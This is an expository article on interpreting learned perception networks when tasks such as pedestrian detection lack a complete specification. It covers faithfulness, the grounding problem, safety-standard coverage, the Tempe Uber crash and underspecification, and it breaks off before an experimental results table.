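# Interpretability of learned perception systems when the task has no clear specification

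## Perception networks and what explaining them means

A perception network is an artificial neural network that takes in sensor data, usually a camera image, and returns scores for what the image may contain, such as a pedestrian, a tumour or a red traffic light. Interpretability is the study of how such systems reach their outputs. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) also applies the term to the design of systems that people can understand from the start. Engineers train networks for these tasks partly because nobody has written down rules that settle every case, and this lack of rules is a recurring issue in debates over how to explain the networks.

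In a basic example, a car's camera produces a small colour picture, 224 pixels on each side, and a network classifies it as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A real car must also locate the people in a wide street scene, a harder task called detection, but the simpler classifier has all the parts that matter here.

### From pixels to a score

A computer represents the picture as an array of numbers whose dimensions are height, width and colour channel. Our picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel in red, green or blue.

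The network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (a common one turns every negative sum into zero). The result is the unit's activation. The activations of a whole layer, listed in order, are that layer's representation of the picture, which the next layer takes as input. Without the nonlinear function, the whole stack would reduce to a single weighted sum of pixels, and a person in a black coat and a person in a white one would tend to push that sum in opposite directions.

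The last layer has one unit per class. *Machine Learning and Quantum Devices* (2021) describes the usual next step, in which a function called softmax rescales the units' outputs so that they are positive and add up to one. If the "pedestrian" unit outputs 2 and the "no pedestrian" unit outputs −1, softmax raises e to each of these powers and divides each result by their sum, giving about 0.95 and 0.05. People often read the 0.95 as a 95% chance that somebody is there, but it is only a score until someone checks how often pictures with that score contain a person.

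A gradient measures how fast one number in this chain changes as another changes slightly. For example, the gradient of the pedestrian score with respect to a pixel shows whether brightening that pixel a little would raise or lower the score, and how steeply. Some saliency maps, which score the regions of an image by importance, start from this gradient. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights.

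### Training and the held-out test

The weights start out random, so the scores are effectively random too. Training needs a set of pictures that people have labelled and a loss, which is a single number that grows as the network's scores depart from the labels. For classification, the standard loss is cross-entropy, which for one picture is minus the logarithm of the score the network gave the correct class. For the picture above, the loss is about 0.05 if it shows a pedestrian and about 3 if it shows a postbox, since the network gave "postbox" a score of only 0.05.

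Gradient descent then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that almost all deep learning uses slight variants of this procedure, most often one that estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. After many thousands of steps, the scores mostly agree with the labels, though no engineer has chosen any individual weight.

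Agreement with the training labels is weak evidence of accuracy on other pictures, since a large enough network can fit the training pictures while getting worse on others. Engineers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of training. They use the loss on a validation set to decide when to stop training, and report accuracy on a separate test set. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, removed from their training collections the images that also occurred in the test sets, because a network can score well on a test image by memorizing it during training. Even a test without this overlap covers only the kinds of pictures that somebody collected.

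### Two architectures and the pretrained base

For most of the 2010s, the classifier would have been a convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters across the picture, and each filter applies the same weights at every position. A unit in an early layer therefore depends only on a small neighbourhood of the picture, and when a pattern moves left, the response to it moves left too. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet recognition contest, until the vision transformer arrived.

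The vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side. Our picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. It also puts an extra list at the front, called the class token, which corresponds to no patch. A series of layers then updates every list by mixing in information from all the others, an operation called attention. A patch at the kerb can therefore affect the representation of a patch in the sky from the first layer onward. The final state of the class token represents the whole picture, and a small classification head turns it into scores. This design has less knowledge about images built into it than a convolutional network does, so it needs more training data. When trained on only the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the transformers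 scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks, but with up to 300 million images they matched or beat them.

Few teams now collect that much data for one task. Instead, they adapt a network that someone else has trained on a general objective. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant paradigm in computer vision, with uses in clinical decision support and autonomous driving. Three pretrained models recur below.

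*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between the representations of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. A user can then build a classifier without labelled images by typing in class names, and CLIP gives each image the name whose representation is most similar to the image's. On ImageNet, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

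SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, was introduced by Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. It replaces the competition within each batch with a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether each image and text belong together. This made training more efficient, and more accurate when batches are small. The difference is minor for explaining the resulting model, since captions shape the representation in both.

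*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision network on images without captions. The main part of the training set is 1,689 million images selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images. A "student" network receives different crops of one picture and learns to match the output of a "teacher", which is a slowly updated average of the student itself. The student also learns to predict the representations of hidden patches. Researchers call this training self-supervised because the learning signal comes from the images alone. The largest model has 6.7 billion weights, and the team distilled it into smaller ones. They also found a problem that matters for explanation. As training went on, accuracy on whole-image classification kept rising, but the representation of each patch became less tied to its own place in the picture. To repair this, they added a loss that keeps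 the similarities among patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network.

An engineer can make a pedestrian classifier from DINOv3 by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a new head on labelled street pictures. In the base-sized model, the class token is a list of 768 numbers, so a two-class head has about 1,500 weights, while the frozen part has close to 90 million. Training on the pedestrian task therefore sets fewer than one weight in fifty thousand, so explaining the classifier mostly means explaining a network that was trained for something else.

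Researchers often use frozen networks this way. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares 24 of them on spotting faked faces, and *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) cites several road-scene systems that use a frozen DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to perform better in bad weather. It is less clear how well freezing works for detection. Siméoni and colleagues report leading results on a standard detection benchmark with a frozen base, whereas *SIGMA* (2026), which discusses pretrained vision models more generally, found that they often do worse at detection when frozen. If the engineer also updates the base (fine-tuning), the pedestrian labels influence every weight, but the base still starts from the weights set by pretraining.

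### What counts as an explanation

Suppose the classifier misses a woman pushing a bicycle at dusk, and the engineer asks why. A local explanation answers that question by accounting for one output for one picture. A global explanation describes which properties of pictures raise the pedestrian score in general, and by what steps. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace separate lines of research to the two questions, with the local one becoming more important as networks grew large and the global one as they began to generalise in more impressive ways. Local explanations do not simply combine into a global one. Legs might explain the output for each of a hundred pictures, and the engineer would still not know how the classifier responds to someone in a wheelchair with a blanket over their knees.

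Both questions take the trained network as given. Another approach, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as older than either, is to build a model that people can read in the first place. Rudner and Toner give the example of a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. It has one weight for each input, and anyone can see what each weight does. This approach is poorly suited to pixels, so designers of readable vision models often use a concept bottleneck. The network first scores a short list of named concepts, such as "upright shape", "two legs" and "head", then computes its answer from those scores alone. *DDxBasis* (2026) puts such a bottleneck on a frozen DINOv3 for diagnosis from medical images. Readers can see how the concept scores lead to the answer, but a large pretrained network is still involved in producing those scores from pixels, and a unit labeled "two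 legs" may respond to something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give a similar but more general warning in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that the claim that a model is readable by design needs the same testing as any explanation produced afterwards. Their example is attention weights, which many researchers had treated as a ready-made account of a network's reasoning until several studies cast doubt on that.

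Such testing requires distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which are easily confused. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. Suppose our classifier relies heavily on the white stripes of zebra crossings. A coloured overlay that highlights the person standing on the stripes would be plausible but unfaithful. An overlay that highlights the stripes would be faithful, but a hurried engineer might dismiss it as a fault in the tool. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong. For example, a person-shaped outline around a postbox may persuade someone that the classifier's output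 was justified.

Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They also argue that people cannot check whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because it has to be simpler than the model to be useful and so leaves something out. The sensible question is whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose and range of inputs.

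### Open weights and the "black box"

Rudner and Toner think "black box", a common term for neural networks, is "not quite right", and the models above illustrate why. OpenAI released CLIP's weights along with the paper. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares eight pretrained networks, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3, all from public checkpoints (files of trained weights). Anyone with such a file can print every weight, run a picture through the network, record every activation and compute any gradient. A neuroscientist has nothing like this access to a brain. If a company keeps its weights secret, its classifier is literally a black box to a regulator, but publishing the weights would give the regulator the same access.

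Publishing the weights would not tell the regulator why the woman with the bicycle went unnoticed. Reading the base-sized DINOv3 at one weight per second would take nearly three years, and the largest version more than two centuries, but the larger problem is working out what the weights mean. In the salary model, a weight applies to "age", which means the same thing for every person. An early weight in the classifier applies to a position within a patch, which may show asphalt in one picture and a sleeve in the next. Later weights apply to activations that have no names. Each step of the arithmetic is clear, but no single step corresponds to a rule that a bicycle makes a pedestrian less likely.

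Sharkey and colleagues count someone as understanding a network's decision-making if that person can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Having the weights alone does not meet this standard. Someone with the weights can run the network on a given picture, but this only shows what it does with that picture and does not help with pictures they have not thought to try.

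Their review also includes an example of the gap between having a network's weights and understanding what it computes. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed third. They had every weight from the start, but only later analysis revealed that the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Hardly anyone would use this method to do such a sum by hand. The pedestrian classifier is vastly larger than that network, and there is no exact rule for what counts as a pedestrian, whereas modular addition has a rule that gives the right answer for every possible input.

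## What a specification is and why perception tasks lack one

A specification is a statement that determines the correct output for every admissible input, including inputs nobody has seen yet. Modular addition and sorting a list of numbers both have one. Two conditions are enough to specify sorting: no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and each number appears as many times in the output as in the input. For the input 3, 1, 2, only 1, 2, 3 meets both. The same conditions determine the correct output for any other list, and a short program can check an output against them, whatever method produced it.

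Now suppose the task is to sort people by age. Two forty-year-olds can appear in either order, so the conditions no longer determine a single output and are only a partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, write complete and partial specifications in the same logical form. A precondition defines the legal inputs, and for every legal input I, the pair (I, F(I)) must satisfy a postcondition, where F is the function the software computes. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one allows at least one and sometimes several.

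When a specification says to sort people by age, one extra rule, that people of equal age stay in their original order, is enough to leave only one correct output. Nobody has found rules that define "pedestrian" as completely.

### Definitions of "pedestrian" and the cases that break them

For the classifier, F takes an array of 150,528 numbers and returns yes or no. A complete specification would be a condition that all pictures of pedestrians satisfy and no other pictures do. Salay and Czarnecki offer two weaker conditions and claim only that each holds with high likelihood. The first, meant as a necessary condition, is that a pedestrian is less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall. The second, meant as a sufficient condition, is that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is a pedestrian.

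The height condition also admits postboxes and dogs, which is acceptable because a necessary condition need not exclude everything else. The body-parts condition leaves out wheelchair users, which is also acceptable because a sufficient condition need not cover everyone. But a standing bronze statue with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head meets the body-parts condition, so the condition is not sufficient. Salay and Czarnecki suggest adding context, for example that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin. This helps with mannequins but not with statues on the pavement.

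Dictionary definitions don't settle what counts as a pedestrian either. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries, starts from Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Delseny and colleagues concede in a footnote that one could call this definition wrong rather than ambiguous. If engineers write "person" instead, the dictionary defines that as "human", and each further definition relies on another word that needs defining just as much.

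A woman pushing a bicycle is going on foot, so she fits the dictionary definition, but the frame may hide one of her legs, in which case she fails the body-parts condition. If she rests one foot on a pedal and scoots along, it is unclear whether she is still on foot.

Reflections and posters raise a different problem. A reflection in a shop window comes from a real person standing somewhere else, and two careful people who both understand the scene could disagree about whether the picture contains a pedestrian. If the question is whether the car might hit someone where the reflection appears, the answer is clearly no, though the person casting it may be about to step out from behind a van. The same ambiguity arises with a life-size photograph of a runner on the side of a bus. The right answer depends on what the car will use it for, which "pedestrian or no pedestrian" doesn't specify.

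### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki can write their body-parts condition in formal logic, so the difficulty is not only that English is vague. In outline, the formula requires that the picture contain two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, all connected. A computer could evaluate it if someone supplied tests for "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head" that work on pixels, but nobody has such tests. A leg and a bollard may both appear as a dark vertical band twelve pixels wide. Defining a leg as a thigh, a knee and a shin doesn't help, because those parts would need pixel tests too.

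Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a related puzzle in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning. The formula defines one unspecifiable term using four others. Sorting doesn't have this problem because computers already have a "smaller than" operation for numbers.

To address this, they suggest a specification language closer to the image. A deformable part model represents a body as a wire frame of connected parts, which a person can read and a program can fit to an image. Other researchers have used such models to detect pedestrians. But the model still learns partly from example images, so the definitions ultimately rest on examples. The result is perhaps better called a readable model than a specification in the strict sense.

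There are reasons to be pessimistic about writing a specification, though none of this proves that one is impossible. Salay and Czarnecki cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) call writing a specification hard, and perhaps impossible for tasks that involve a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person. In the meantime, engineers have to build the car without a specification.

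### Why a training set is no substitute

The labelled pictures show what people mean by "pedestrian", but only for those pictures. With 256 brightness levels per number, the count of possible inputs to the classifier has more than 362,000 digits. Most of these arrays are visual noise, but the street scenes among them vastly outnumber any labelled collection. A program that stored every training picture with its label and answered "no pedestrian" to everything else would agree perfectly with the training set, but it would be lethal on a road because it would miss every pedestrian in a new picture.

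Salay and Czarnecki's main objection to treating a training set as a specification is that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set is finite and may not be typical of the rest. Dangerous situations tend to be rare, so a training set that matches ordinary traffic will contain few of them. Streets also change after the data is collected. Successful training doesn't verify the network either, because training fits the network to the same labels that would be used to check it.

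Delseny and colleagues nevertheless want engineers to treat the dataset as part of the specification, because for some functions data may be the only way to express what people intend. They conclude that the data must then meet the same standards as any other requirement, such as correctness and completeness. Salay and Czarnecki also ask for written requirements on the data, so the two positions are closer than they seem. In the terms used here, a dataset is a partial specification that fixes the answer for the pictures it contains and leaves it open for all others.

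A representative dataset would narrow the gap, but showing that a dataset is representative raises a version of the original problem. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. To show that a million pictures represent the streets where a car will drive, an engineer first needs a description of those streets, including how often wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles appear. Even with a perfectly representative sample, the people labeling the images would still have to decide the question about reflections.

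### Wrong labels, unclear pictures and bad objectives

Errors caused by wrong labels or uninformative images are easy to blame on a missing specification. If an annotator clicks "no pedestrian" on a clear picture of a child, the label is wrong, and a second annotator can correct it. If the picture shows a dark smudge at the far end of an unlit street, somebody either is or isn't standing there, but the pixels don't show which, because a person or a post could produce the same smudge. A better camera would help in this case, but not a better definition of "pedestrian".

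The training objective can also be wrong when everyone agrees on the labels. Ordinary cross-entropy assigns the same loss to a score of 0.05 on the correct class whether the network has missed a child or mistaken a postbox for a child. The engineers know that missing a child is worse, but the loss does not reflect this unless they weight missed people more heavily.

None of these repairs works for the reflection. The picture is sharp, the annotators are attentive, and everybody knows where the real person is, but the label still depends on a decision that nobody has made. *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by someone who trained as a vision scientist and worked on self-driving cars, makes the same distinction. It argues that wrong or ambiguous labels are fairly tractable as long as the task has a definite right answer, but that most of the useful judgments people make by sight have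 no such answer, and people differ in what they see. The essay draws on professional experience and does not measure how often annotators disagree, so "most" is best read as a practitioner's impression.

Teams often need a single label anyway. Suppose seven out of ten annotators count the reflection as a pedestrian and the team records the majority answer. That label is indistinguishable from the label on a clear picture of a child. A network that gives the minority answer is marked wrong on the test, although it has made no mistake about the scene. Keeping all ten answers would preserve the disagreement but would not settle what the car should do. The essay therefore proposes judging labels by their usefulness for driving, though it also says that tools for doing so hardly exist.

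### What the gap costs under a safety standard

Car makers have an established way of arguing that software is safe, which depends on specifications. ISO 26262 is the international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronic systems malfunction. Its part on software lists 83 methods and grades how strongly each is recommended at four risk levels. They include verification methods, such as inspecting the code or proving a property of it, and testing methods, such as running the software and checking the result.

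Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of this remains without a specification or without a model that people can read. With a readable model but no specification, they put the remaining share at 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification but an unreadable model, they put it at 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. This contrast makes sense because an inspector has to follow the implementation, whereas a tester mostly needs to know what the output should have been.

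To get these scores, they gave each method 1 if it still applies under the condition and 0 if it does not. They weighted recommended methods by 1 and highly recommended methods by 2, then divided the total weight of the applicable methods by the total weight of all methods. Suppose a risk level has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and the missing specification rules out one of the highly recommended ones. The score is then (2 + 1)/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. The published figures are averages over the four risk levels, whose scores differ very little.

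The score weights each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, and nobody measured how many faults each method catches. A score of 0.50 therefore does not mean that the software is half as safe or that engineers will find half as many faults. The ones and zeros are also the two researchers' judgements, and readers cannot check them because the researchers published the formula without the method-by-method list. A yes-or-no judgement is also crude, because the researchers later acknowledge that requirements-based tests can cover whatever a partial specification covers.

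The biggest omission is a score for when both the specification and a readable model are missing, the case that matters most for a pedestrian network. If a method that is unusable without one of these is also unusable without both, the scores for this case can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

The count also concerns the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. ISO published a second edition in 2018 and a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024, so the count doesn't show how many of the current rules a network can satisfy. Even in 2018, ISO 26262 covered only hazards caused by malfunctions. Another standard, still in preparation at the time, was meant to cover hazards that arise when a system works as designed, such as a classifier missing a wheelchair user because it never learned to recognise one.

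Salay and Czarnecki propose amending the requirements rather than keeping neural networks out of cars. One amendment would have engineers analyse why each test passed or failed, because a network can pass for the wrong reason when there is no specification of which properties of a picture should matter. They also think a reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without any specification, since everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. Both proposals assume that the network is interpretable enough for someone to find out why it produced its output.

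### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timed record of how the system classified her. The first detection came from radar, and the later labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

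| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
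| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her when the car was still about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not use her motion to predict her path. When a label lasted long enough, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, but she was walking across it.

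The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

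It is unclear how much of this was due to the lack of a specification for "pedestrian". The woman with the bicycle is certainly a hard case, and the system's labels for her kept changing. The NTSB is not quite consistent about why she was not labeled a pedestrian. In one passage, it says this was because she was not at a crosswalk. In a later one, it says the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing when they were away from a crosswalk. The second account fits better with the rest of the report, in which a pedestrian elsewhere on the road had no assigned goal but could still get a predicted path if the label stayed the same for long enough.

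Whichever account is right, ordinary design decisions contributed much to the crash. Engineers can decide without defining a pedestrian that software should remember where an object was a moment ago, or that it should brake when a crash is imminent. Uber changed both rules afterwards. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, which reportedly recognised the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new software also contained other changes, so the result cannot show which one would have saved her.

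The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators were among the contributing factors. Its investigators noted that the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and that operators had occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber therefore had good reason to expect this case, even though it was hard for the classifier.

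### Specifying the car instead of the classifier

Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers may not need a formal specification of the learned component and should instead specify the behaviour of the whole system. For example, they could require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. The Tempe car failed by that standard, however its software classified the woman, whether as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else.

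Salay and Czarnecki similarly recommend asking, before training a network, whether ordinary code could meet a stricter requirement that serves the same purpose. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but they think "detect obstacles within 10 metres" could have one and be implemented with lidar, radar and conventional signal processing. A car that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian.

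Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) built *VERIFAI*, a tool that tests systems in this way. In one experiment, a simulated car had to get around a disabled vehicle behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The specification, written in a logic that can express timing, required the car to keep its distance from the cones and not to overshoot the lane change. The tool looked for a violation by varying the positions of the objects, the colour of the disabled vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

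Finding this fault didn't require defining a traffic cone in pixels, because somebody had placed the cones in the simulator and their positions were known. This advantage extends only to objects that somebody has modelled. If the simulator has no reflections or people scooting on bicycles, searching its scenes won't reveal how the network handles them. Even when a search finds no violation, it may have missed one.

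The whole-car approach also leaves part of the difficulty in defining "object". A drifting plastic bag is an object, but a car that brakes hard for every bag risks being hit from behind. Uber delayed its brakes because of false alarms, which suggests that its system could not reliably decide what counted as an obstacle. The minimum-distance rule needs refinement too, because another driver can cause a violation by pulling up too close.

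Labels still matter for good driving. Salay and Czarnecki note that a pedestrian's next move is harder to predict than that of an object obeying simple physical laws, so a car should plan more cautiously around people. If a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it needs to know which one is a person. System-level specification is even less promising for a tumour classifier, which has no equivalent of keeping a safe distance. The specification would have to refer to diagnoses or to patients' health, which are hardly easier to define. System-level specification is the best of the replies for collision avoidance, largely because avoiding collisions depends less than other tasks on what the obstacle is.

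### Writing down part of the answer

Another option is to accept that the class has no complete definition and write the strongest partial specification available. Salay and Czarnecki would use it to select training data, shape the loss, and monitor the network on the road. In one of their designs, a car falls back on the height rule when the network's confidence is low and treats any object under eight feet as a pedestrian. This is far too cautious as a general policy but reasonable for doubtful cases. The rule would treat a statue as a person, but that mistake does little harm.

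A partial specification can also relate outputs to each other without specifying any one of them. An invariant requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way: F(g(I)) = F(I), where g makes the change. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, the pedestrian classifier should give the same output when the content of the picture moves one pixel to the right. Invariants are attractive because a program can test them on any picture, labelled or not.

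Taken literally, though, the invariant is false. After 224 applications, the person has left the picture, but the rule still requires the answer "pedestrian". Requiring that the person stay in the frame would fix this, but the rule would then need a test for "person". The rule about adding snow has the same flaw, since enough snow will hide anybody. Such rules are still useful for small changes, where exceptions are rare. But there seems to be a trade-off: conditions that a program can easily check, such as height, do little to define a pedestrian, while more informative conditions, such as having legs, bring back the grounding problem.

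### Human judgement and written definitions

Engineers could instead define the correct answer as whatever a careful person would say. This works for scoring a test, because people can judge almost any street picture, including kinds that nobody foresaw. But people judge only the pictures they are shown, one at a time, while a specification would let an engineer reason about all the pictures nobody has been shown. The engineer would also have to decide which people to ask, how long they may look, and whether they see a single frame or a video. Whatever the engineer decides, people may still split seven to three on the reflection.

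Human performance can also serve as a standard for results, for example by requiring that a car hit no more people per mile than an attentive driver would. The NTSB made this kind of judgement when it concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. This standard does not depend on the disputed labels. But because it is an average, if wheelchair users are rare on the test routes, a car could meet it and still recognise none of them.

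Vision-language models have revived the idea of a written definition. Instead of a bare class name, an engineer could give CLIP a more careful description, such as "a person on foot or in a wheelchair who is physically present on or near the road, not a statue, a reflection or a picture of a person". This text looks much like the missing specification, because it applies to every future image and colleagues can read it and argue about it.

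However, the words affect the output only through the model, and nothing in CLIP's training guarantees that the phrase "not a statue" will lower the score of a statue. Nobody specified how "wheelchair" should relate to pixels, so the grounding problem remains in the learned weights. The prompt and the weights together determine an output for every image, as any classifier does, even a bad one, but the engineer wanted a statement of what the output should be.

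The engineer needs pictures of statues, reflections and wheelchair users, and people to judge them, to find out whether the model follows the definition. The written definition is useful here, perhaps more than as a prompt. If it excludes reflections, the seven annotators and the three can at least apply the same rule.

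## How a missing specification leaves open what a network learns

A written definition can make the labels consistent, but it doesn't show which rule the network has learned from them. Many rules can fit every labelled picture and still give different answers for a new one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

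Training examples can leave open what a network learns, even in modular addition if they cover only some of the sums. Anyone can check the network's answers to the remaining sums, because the rule for modular addition is known. There is no such rule for what counts as a pedestrian, so an engineer who trains a network to detect pedestrians may never find out that a quite different model would have passed the same test.

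### Four rules with perfect scores

Suppose someone trains a network to tell cows from camels using 800 photographs, then tests it on another 200. In all 1,000, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A network that classifies by the animal's shape scores 100% on the test, and so does one that classifies only by the ground. In a new set of photographs, 10% show camels on grass, 10% show cows on sand, and the rest follow the original pattern. The network that uses shape still scores 100%, but the one that uses the ground drops to 80%.

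Two more rules fit the original photographs, one that requires both cues for "camel" and one that accepts either.

| What triggers the answer "camel" | Original test images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Camel shape | 100% | 100% |
| Sand | 100% | 80% |
| Camel shape and sand | 100% | 90% |
| Camel shape or sand | 100% | 90% |

The original images contain only two of the four combinations of shape and background. They don't determine the answers for the other two, so 2² = 4 rules fit the images perfectly. With five yes-or-no cues that always agree, 30 combinations never occur, and 2³⁰ (more than a billion) rules have perfect scores. A million more photographs of the same kind would not eliminate any of these rules, but a single labeled photograph of a camel on grass would eliminate half of them.

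The architecture, the starting weights and the method of adjusting them all make a network more likely to learn some of these rules than others, a tendency that researchers call inductive bias. If a network can pick up green and yellow more easily than humps, it will probably learn the rule that uses the background.

The same problem can occur without a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues also show it in a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%. In their simulations, pairs of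 values that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the arbitrary starting value of D determined which pair the fitting procedure returned.

### The meaning of the label decides which rule is the shortcut

The background rule looks like the mistake because the label is "camel". If the same photographs came from a land-use survey, with the labels "pasture" and "desert", the background rule would be correct, the shape rule would be the shortcut, and their scores on the new images would swap. The pixels and the network's weights could be identical in both cases.

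In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out that a network has to go by shape and ignore the background to label birds correctly in street scenes, but that colour or texture may be a sensible cue for traffic signs and medical images. They define the underspecification gap as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform the task as desired.

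Even the people who made a dataset would sometimes struggle to say what a label means. In the talk *Why Do Our Models Learn?*, Madry (2020) described how ImageNet's creators ran an image search for each class name and asked people whether the pictures contained the named object. A search for "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, returned pictures of soldiers in full dress. People asked to name the main object would probably say "military uniform", but ImageNet's label is the helmet. Madry's group found that networks become good at predicting which object the label refers to. This is the right behavior for scoring well on ImageNet, but it is a shortcut if the goal is to name what a person would name.

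D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a direct conflict between the data and the goal. In one example of such a conflict, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous, and a network trained on photographs of those lesions can learn to rely on the ink. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information outside the picture, so a network has to use them to get the highest score. Every well-trained network would then rely on the ink. The cows and camels example is underspecified because a network can get the best possible score without the shortcut, so two training runs may produce different rules.

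### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

To find out which rule a network follows, an engineer needs pictures on which the rules disagree. D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests. A stratified test compares scores across groups, such as people on foot and people in wheelchairs. A shifted test uses pictures that differ from the training data in a known way, for example with snow added. A contrastive test changes one thing that shouldn't affect the output, such as the colour of a coat, and checks whether the output changes. Each test checks a partial specification, so somebody has to think of the requirement first.

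For their main vision experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times from the same checkpoint. They stress-tested both sets of models on ImageNet-C, which applies synthetic corruptions to ImageNet pictures, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

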